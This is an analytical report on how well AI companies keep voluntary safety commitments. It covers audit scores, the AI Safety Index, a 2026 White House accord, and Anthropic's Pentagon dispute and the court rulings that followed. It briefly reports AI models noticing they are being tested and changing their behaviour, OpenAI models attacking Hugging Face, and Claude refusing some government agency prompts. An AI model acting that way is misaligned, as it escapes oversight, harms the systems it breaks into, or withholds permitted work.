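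The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has "a robust insider threat detection program". They looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company earned a point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and nothing if the documents were too vague or the researchers found none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

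The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Anthropic's 80% is 24 points out of 30, made up as follows.

| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking its own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 of 3 | 35% |
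| Sharing information on risks | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on its models | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |

Anthropic earned full marks for red-teaming because it described tests by its own staff and by outside experts, covering all the dangers the commitment lists. It lost a point on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say they restricted access to the weights. It scored nothing on society's greatest challenges, partly because it offered courses on using Claude without aiming them at students or workers.

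Anthropic made no audio or image models, so the researchers gave it full marks, four of its 24 points, on the commitment to mark AI-made content. Without that commitment, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. Half of the 16 companies got full marks for the same reason, which is one reason the commitment looks so well kept. Still, the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84% on it, higher than for any other commitment.

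The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages, 17% and 23%, which differ only because Palantir gets zero in their text and full marks in their detailed scores. Companies probably scored low because they don't want to tell thieves how they guard the weights, and the researchers accept that full openness could undermine security. It would be surprising if companies neglected this promise more than the others, because the weights are among a lab's most valuable property. The chemical industry's record also suggests that companies keep promises that protect themselves.

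The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more damaging. Eight companies scored zero, and a company has no reason to keep a reward scheme secret, since it works only if people know about it.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Early signers and forum members

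The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These are largely the same finding, because six of the seven early signers belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early may matter less than whatever the forum's members have in common. Membership itself earned some points, since the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, both on sharing information, but those two points account for only about 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The members were also bigger companies or more advanced developers than most of the others, with more to report and more staff to write the reports.

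Wang and colleagues suggest that the first companies to sign were those whose business practices already fitted the commitments. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the commitments constrained a company. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a promise, which hardly any do.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. The fourth and latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety concerns a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

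The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on the domains they knew best and could decide how to weigh the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain on a scale from 0 to 4.3, then averaged the domain scores.

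| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
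| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

In the first edition, Anthropic earned a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore improved since 2024, but most of the recent changes have been downgrades. Some were very small, with OpenAI missing a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missing a D- by 0.05. The institute also added two indicators and a new grader, so a one-step change in grade may not reflect anything the company did.

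The graders' comments on who can stop a release are better evidence of constraints than the grades. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the nonprofit's safety committee has a separate power to halt releases. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no defined decision-maker and no procedure linking a breached safety threshold to the decision to deploy, and they called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

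One of the new indicators covers military use, including related safeguards and openness. It is one of nine on current harms, and the graders discussed it explicitly only for Anthropic. They credited the company with "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. A refusal can therefore raise a company's grade in the latest edition, but the published grades don't show by how much.

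### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop safety frameworks for severe risks, among other things. Nobody appears to have scored all 16 on those promises the way Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The closest substitute is the AI Safety Index, which has an indicator for the Seoul commitments and covers seven of the 16.

Five of the seven had published a framework by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) had not, two years after promising to do so. Because publication is a yes-or-no question, this is as clear a failure as any in these audits.

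Companies could also meet the promise on paper with a weak framework. The graders gave the five companies with frameworks grades from B- (Anthropic) to D (xAI) for that domain. They complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Even the better frameworks had become less binding, because all the leading labs had by then weakened their pledges to pause.

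### How large the gaps are

The labs that stress safety most in their missions score higher, though not in exact order of that emphasis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in the Index. Meta follows at some distance, then two Chinese companies, then xAI. OpenAI beats Google in both audits, although its mission stresses responsible development less than Google's does.

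The leading labs' scores on the White House commitments are too close for the differences to mean much. OpenAI earned 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. xAI never signed the commitments and has no score.

The Index separates the companies more clearly. Anthropic is two full letter grades ahead of xAI, and no reasonable change in the weighting would close that gap, because xAI does worse in every domain. Anthropic also leads Meta by 1.34 points. But it is equally far below an A, and the graders judged its plan for reducing the risk of losing control of AI "sensible but entirely inadequate".

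### What the scores measure

Both audits mainly count disclosure and procedure. None of the 30 White House indicators measures whether a company refused a customer, delayed a product or lost money. A lab would gain a point for publishing a good description of its testing, but not for quietly turning down a $200 million contract on safety grounds.

Both audits also tend to treat a lack of disclosure as failure. Wang and colleagues do so openly, and they acknowledge that companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments. They defend the method by arguing that the promises were public and that companies can control their scores by deciding what to disclose. This is reasonable if the aim is to encourage openness, but it means a zero may reflect a broken promise, a trade secret or a badly organised website. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same difficulty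 and says it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful.

The Index results fit the suspicion that companies score higher when they publish more. The five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked first through fifth, and the four that did not answer ranked last. xAI had answered for every earlier edition but did not in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers probably don't explain the whole drop, because the graders also marked xAI down over reports that people had used its Grok models to make sexual images of minors. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer surveys. Still, answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give the graders more to credit.

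Disclosure does not always help a company's grade. The graders could criticise Anthropic's military work only because it was public, and they did not comment explicitly on other labs' defence contracts.

A more serious weakness is that the Index hardly penalises a company for withdrawing a promise. One grader thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic earned the highest grade of the nine companies for its framework, and its overall grade stayed at C+. A detailed policy with a weaker promise scores higher than no policy at all, which is sensible for grading documents but does little to show whether promises constrain what companies do.

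These audits can identify companies that do very little, but they are much less useful for telling whether a lab with a good policy would follow it when that required a large sacrifice. A lab's rank does not necessarily predict how it would respond to a customer like the Pentagon. The scores also do not certify "how safely individual models perform in production", as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

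### Who judges the promises

Critics object that labs define their own promises, run their own tests and decide whether they have passed. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and described voluntary lab commitments as having the weakest institutional design. Under the definition of accountability Rost uses, outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, and a competent body must be able to compel an explanation and impose consequences. A published promise helps outsiders observe the company but gives no one these powers.

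The audits found that Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information on risks because it published facts about its models, but the promise was to share information with other companies and governments. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, without saying that its scheme covered AI. The Index found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI told the institute that testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model.

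Labs can reply that a published promise at least gives outsiders something to check. Wang and colleagues could reject Meta's and Salesforce's claims because both the promises and the claims were public. Critics likewise documented Anthropic's retreat from its pledge by comparing successive versions of its policy. DeepSeek has never published a safety framework, so outsiders can't check whether it has weakened one. Anthropic also keeps a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

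Outsiders can check whether a company has a safety framework, whether the framework's wording has changed and whether a promised report came out on time. They usually cannot check whether a test was hard enough or whether managers ignored the result. Even full access might not be enough because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An outsider who finds a broken promise can do little except publicise it.

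### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

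The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the dangers.

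The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published a timetable, described in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

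Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord's main addition is an outside party to test whether a company's controls work. The 2023 commitments included outside red-teaming to find faults in models, but didn't assign anyone to check the companies themselves. The accord also adds deadlines, which make it possible to tell when a company has failed to keep a promise. xAI has joined the accord after not joining the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed only the 2023 commitments.

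In other ways the accord requires less than the 2023 commitments, which called for public reports on each major model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board committee, and the published accounts mention no duty to publish anything. Wang and colleagues recommended promises that the public could verify, but the accord leaves verification to directors. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. In the chemical industry, compulsory third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

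An internal team is only useful if managers listen to it. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before its models attacked Hugging Face.

The four layers deal with what models can do and whether companies keep them under control. Like the laws on safety frameworks, they don't govern which customers a company accepts. They also don't cover what a customer may do with a model, and the government that negotiated the accord is itself a customer.

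The accord may change little at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already have some of these arrangements, but xAI must do much more to meet it. In July, AI Safety Index graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no advisory, audit or oversight body. If xAI has all of these by the end of January, the accord will probably be part of the reason.

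## Anthropic's defence work and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the winter before the accord, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to permit uses of Claude that the company had ruled out. The case is useful evidence because the lawsuits that followed revealed emails and memos that neither side had written for the public.

### What Anthropic had already agreed to

Before the dispute, Anthropic was a willing and fairly accommodating military supplier. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, when Anthropic made it available on Palantir's classified platform. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. A Pentagon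 agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

Claude Gov has fewer safeguards than the commercial product. On commercial Claude, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

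Anthropic has also loosened its usage policy for military customers. When it first made exceptions for governments in June 2024, it still banned malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's platforms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, so it had apparently loosened the terms again. None of this clearly conflicts with its mission, since Amodei regards arming democracies as part of that mission.

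### The two uses it kept barred

Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". As worded, these bans do not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to spy on foreigners, investigate one American suspect or help an officer choose a target. Anthropic could not technically enforce the bans or see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

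Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that, judging by the company's training and testing, Claude could not yet do this work safely, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is also partly about reliability. It warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But it also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that current laws do not deal with these new abilities. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain records on millions of people, and a model could read them all, which human staff could never do. Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters'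 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better models would make that problem worse, so this objection would remain even if Claude became more reliable.

Amodei stressed different reasons for the limits to different audiences. In an email to the Pentagon on 15 January 2026, he wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in military operations. Six weeks later he told the public that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Telling a customer that a product isn't ready is more tactful than saying the customer's plans are wrong, so the email does not prove that reliability was his main concern.

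### How the negotiation broke down

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept these two. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

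The Venezuela raid of 3 January then led to a dispute over trust. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports in court that described it raising concerns with Palantir about the capture of Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

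The raid didn't test either red line. Michael himself thought the contract clearly permitted the use, and before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. The executive may have been worried about the law, ethics or whether Claude could do the task. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. That part of his memo was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had already been asking Anthropic for such a term for months, but the order presumably left Michael less room to compromise.

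Both sides were also arguing in public by this time. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. News stories quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude endangered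 national security and that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

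Michael's memo justifying the designation is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael nonetheless emailed Amodei about the contract, apparently with new draft language, and wrote "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received its notice of designation the same day.

### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, a day after the President's order. American forces had used Claude in "various military operations" since 2024, according to a D.C. Circuit order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using AI and said humans made the final decisions.

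Palantir's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

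Neither red line forbade this use if a person approved each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Several people can review targets at once, so the pace doesn't prove that anyone approved them carelessly. But at that pace, the ban on autonomous warfare depends heavily on how much human reviewers check, and Anthropic has no way to find out.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military operates. Voters elect a president, who appoints a defence secretary, while Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do. If a supplier adds its own limits, an unelected company decides which lawful policies the country can carry out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument applies even if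 Anthropic's limits are wise, because another supplier's might be foolish, and a department that accepts one company's conditions will find it harder to refuse the next company's.

Amodei replied that Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A supplier that declines to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. This argument is good while other suppliers have comparable models, but would be much weaker if one company were far ahead. Anthropic's better reply is that a promise of "lawful" use protects people less than it seems to if the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

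The Pentagon also argued that it could not depend on such a supplier in battle. Anthropic's training affects what each version of Claude will refuse to do. A company that thinks a use is wrong might train the next version to refuse it, and officers might find this out only during an operation. Testing may not reveal the problem, because nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches its answers. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

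Some incidents supported this worry. In 2025 commercial Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Michael also testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea for combat.

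Thayer (2026) made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government that is listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

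These arguments are good reasons not to buy from Anthropic, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. They are weaker reasons for declaring the company a security risk. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed, the Pentagon tests each new version first, and every AI supplier trains its models to behave in certain ways. Anthropic differed from the others in having announced moral limits. Such a company may be more likely to train those limits into a model, but one that planned to do so secretly would be unlikely to begin by openly insisting on them in a contract.

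### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sole power to review designations under the newer law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both suits on 9 March.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
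| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "manipulate" a product, among other acts |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Set the designation aside | Left the designation in force |

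#### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted it high security clearances and recorded no concern about supply-chain risk. She noted that the threat of a designation came only after the dispute had reached the press, and that the President and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei publicly refused. She also cited Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was engaging in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

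She also thought the officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential, and Michael was still pursuing a contract after calling the company an unacceptable threat. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

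The technical case for the designation had also weakened. Michael warned in his memo, and again in a court declaration on 17 March, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. By 24 March he was discussing only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic did not have the access to installed models that it would need to do either.

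Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts by hostile parties, not at a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, assessed it himself. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he did not discuss any.

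Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and barred most of the agencies in the case from carrying out the President's ban. But she did not accept Anthropic's argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the other designation. The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate". Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that because Anthropic trains its models to refuse tasks it wants to prevent, it could "deny" the Pentagon a function the Pentagon needed. Anthropic said it had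 no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority gave national security officials considerable latitude. Hegseth had raised what Katsas called the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users. The majority concluded that the President and the secretary must balance the competing risks. It also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later seen the supporting papers and asked Hegseth to reconsider, which he refused to do.

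Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the designation, because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The two courts therefore disagreed about whether the Pentagon would still have made the designation if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly.

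The best evidence for Katsas's view is Hegseth's ultimatum, which made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. The best evidence for Lin's view is that the government stopped civilian agencies from using Claude and forbade contractors all dealings with Anthropic, neither of which was necessary to protect military systems. Both judges may be right about the measures they reviewed, since only Lin reviewed the broader bans. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

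Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive and subversive because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

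Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about supply-chain security better. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products, and the Pentagon could designate any of them. Katsas's reading also means that a supplier's good intentions are no defence, which is awkward for a company whose restrictions come from its mission.

### The request for a rehearing

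On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the petition that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

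Frazier (2026) also criticised the ruling in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

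The request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court takes the case, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

### What the refusal cost

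The contract was small relative to Anthropic's finances. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of the $16.8 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was presumably lower in February, but the whole contract was still worth less than 1% of the $30 billion the company had just raised from investors.

It isn't clear how much of the contract Anthropic has lost. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers told Judge Lin that the company's federal contracts were still in effect, and she attributed this to her preliminary order of 26 March, which blocked the government's measures.

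Anthropic estimated in the California case that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times what the contract could bring in each year. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

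Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, since it needed to show serious harm to get the court's protection. The Justice Department described the designation under section 3252 much more narrowly than Hegseth had described his ban. It said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. If so, the loss would be smaller. It also seems clear that most of the forecast loss has not happened. Reuters reports that Anthropic said the dispute had already cost it billions, but Anthropic gave Lin a forecast of what would happen if all the measures took effect, and she blocked the broadest of them within a month.

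The designation under the 2018 law has been a more lasting burden. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

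The refusal may also have brought in business. Government lawyers noted that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen during the dispute. Lin gave this little weight because her order had held off most of the harm. The growth doesn't show that the refusal attracted customers, because Anthropic also released stronger models in the same months. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so the refusal may have made recruiting easier, but their signatures don't show that they would change jobs.

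### Whether the red lines constrained Anthropic

The refusal passes the test of cost because of what Anthropic stood to lose when it decided, not because of the contract itself. By 26 February Hegseth had threatened it with far more than the loss of one customer. In the inequality from the theory of commitment, his threat raised V, the gain from giving in, by perhaps billions of dollars.

Anthropic may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threatened punishment. The Pentagon plainly valued Claude, and his threat to compel its supply suggested that he did not want to lose it. If Anthropic put the chance of punishment at one in ten, a threatened loss of $2 billion would have meant an expected loss of $200 million, which is still as much as the whole contract.

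Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. Concern for its reputation, rather than conviction, could explain the refusal, since Amodei had publicly called for red lines and would have looked foolish if he had then dropped them. But Anthropic was already refusing in private emails in December, before his essay and the press coverage. Its Pentagon contracts had contained the two bans even earlier, although the public could not read them and Anthropic could not enforce them. The emails suggest that conviction mattered more than reputation, but they are not conclusive, because a company negotiating with a government department must expect leaks.

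Anthropic's doubts about its product explain the weapons ban reasonably well, but not completely. A supplier that worried only about malfunctions could have warned the Pentagon in writing and let it take the risk. Most companies would probably have done so once refusing threatened to cost them billions. Anthropic insisted on a ban instead, which suggests it cared about the people a malfunction might kill and not just its own liability.

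The mission explains the surveillance ban better than any other motive. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The company made this statement in a lawsuit, so it deserves some caution, but Anthropic's conduct supports it. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions on military use, and in the same week it dropped its pledge to pause development, yet it refused to give way on the use that it considered a threat to democracy.

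Anthropic has also kept the two bans so far, through the ultimatum, the President's order, both designations and its defeat in September. Holding out was easier because Lin's order limited the damage and the government still wanted access to Mythos. Rivals made it harder by agreeing to supply the Pentagon.

It is less certain how firm the red lines were in the private talks. If Michael's account of the meeting on 4 December is right, Anthropic was prepared to consider exceptions case by case, so the red lines would in effect have required the Pentagon to ask permission. On 4 March, after the President's order, Michael still thought that Anthropic's latest draft had brought the two sides "very close" to a deal. Either he was ready to accept some form of the two bans, or Anthropic was ready to soften them.

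## How OpenAI, Google and others answered the same Pentagon demand

Within the same few months, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" and made nearly the same demand of Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four labs had started from similar contracts. In July 2025 CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, gave each of them an award worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site sued to obtain, shows that each lab promised to build prototypes, brief the department on its coming models and take part in simulated crises.

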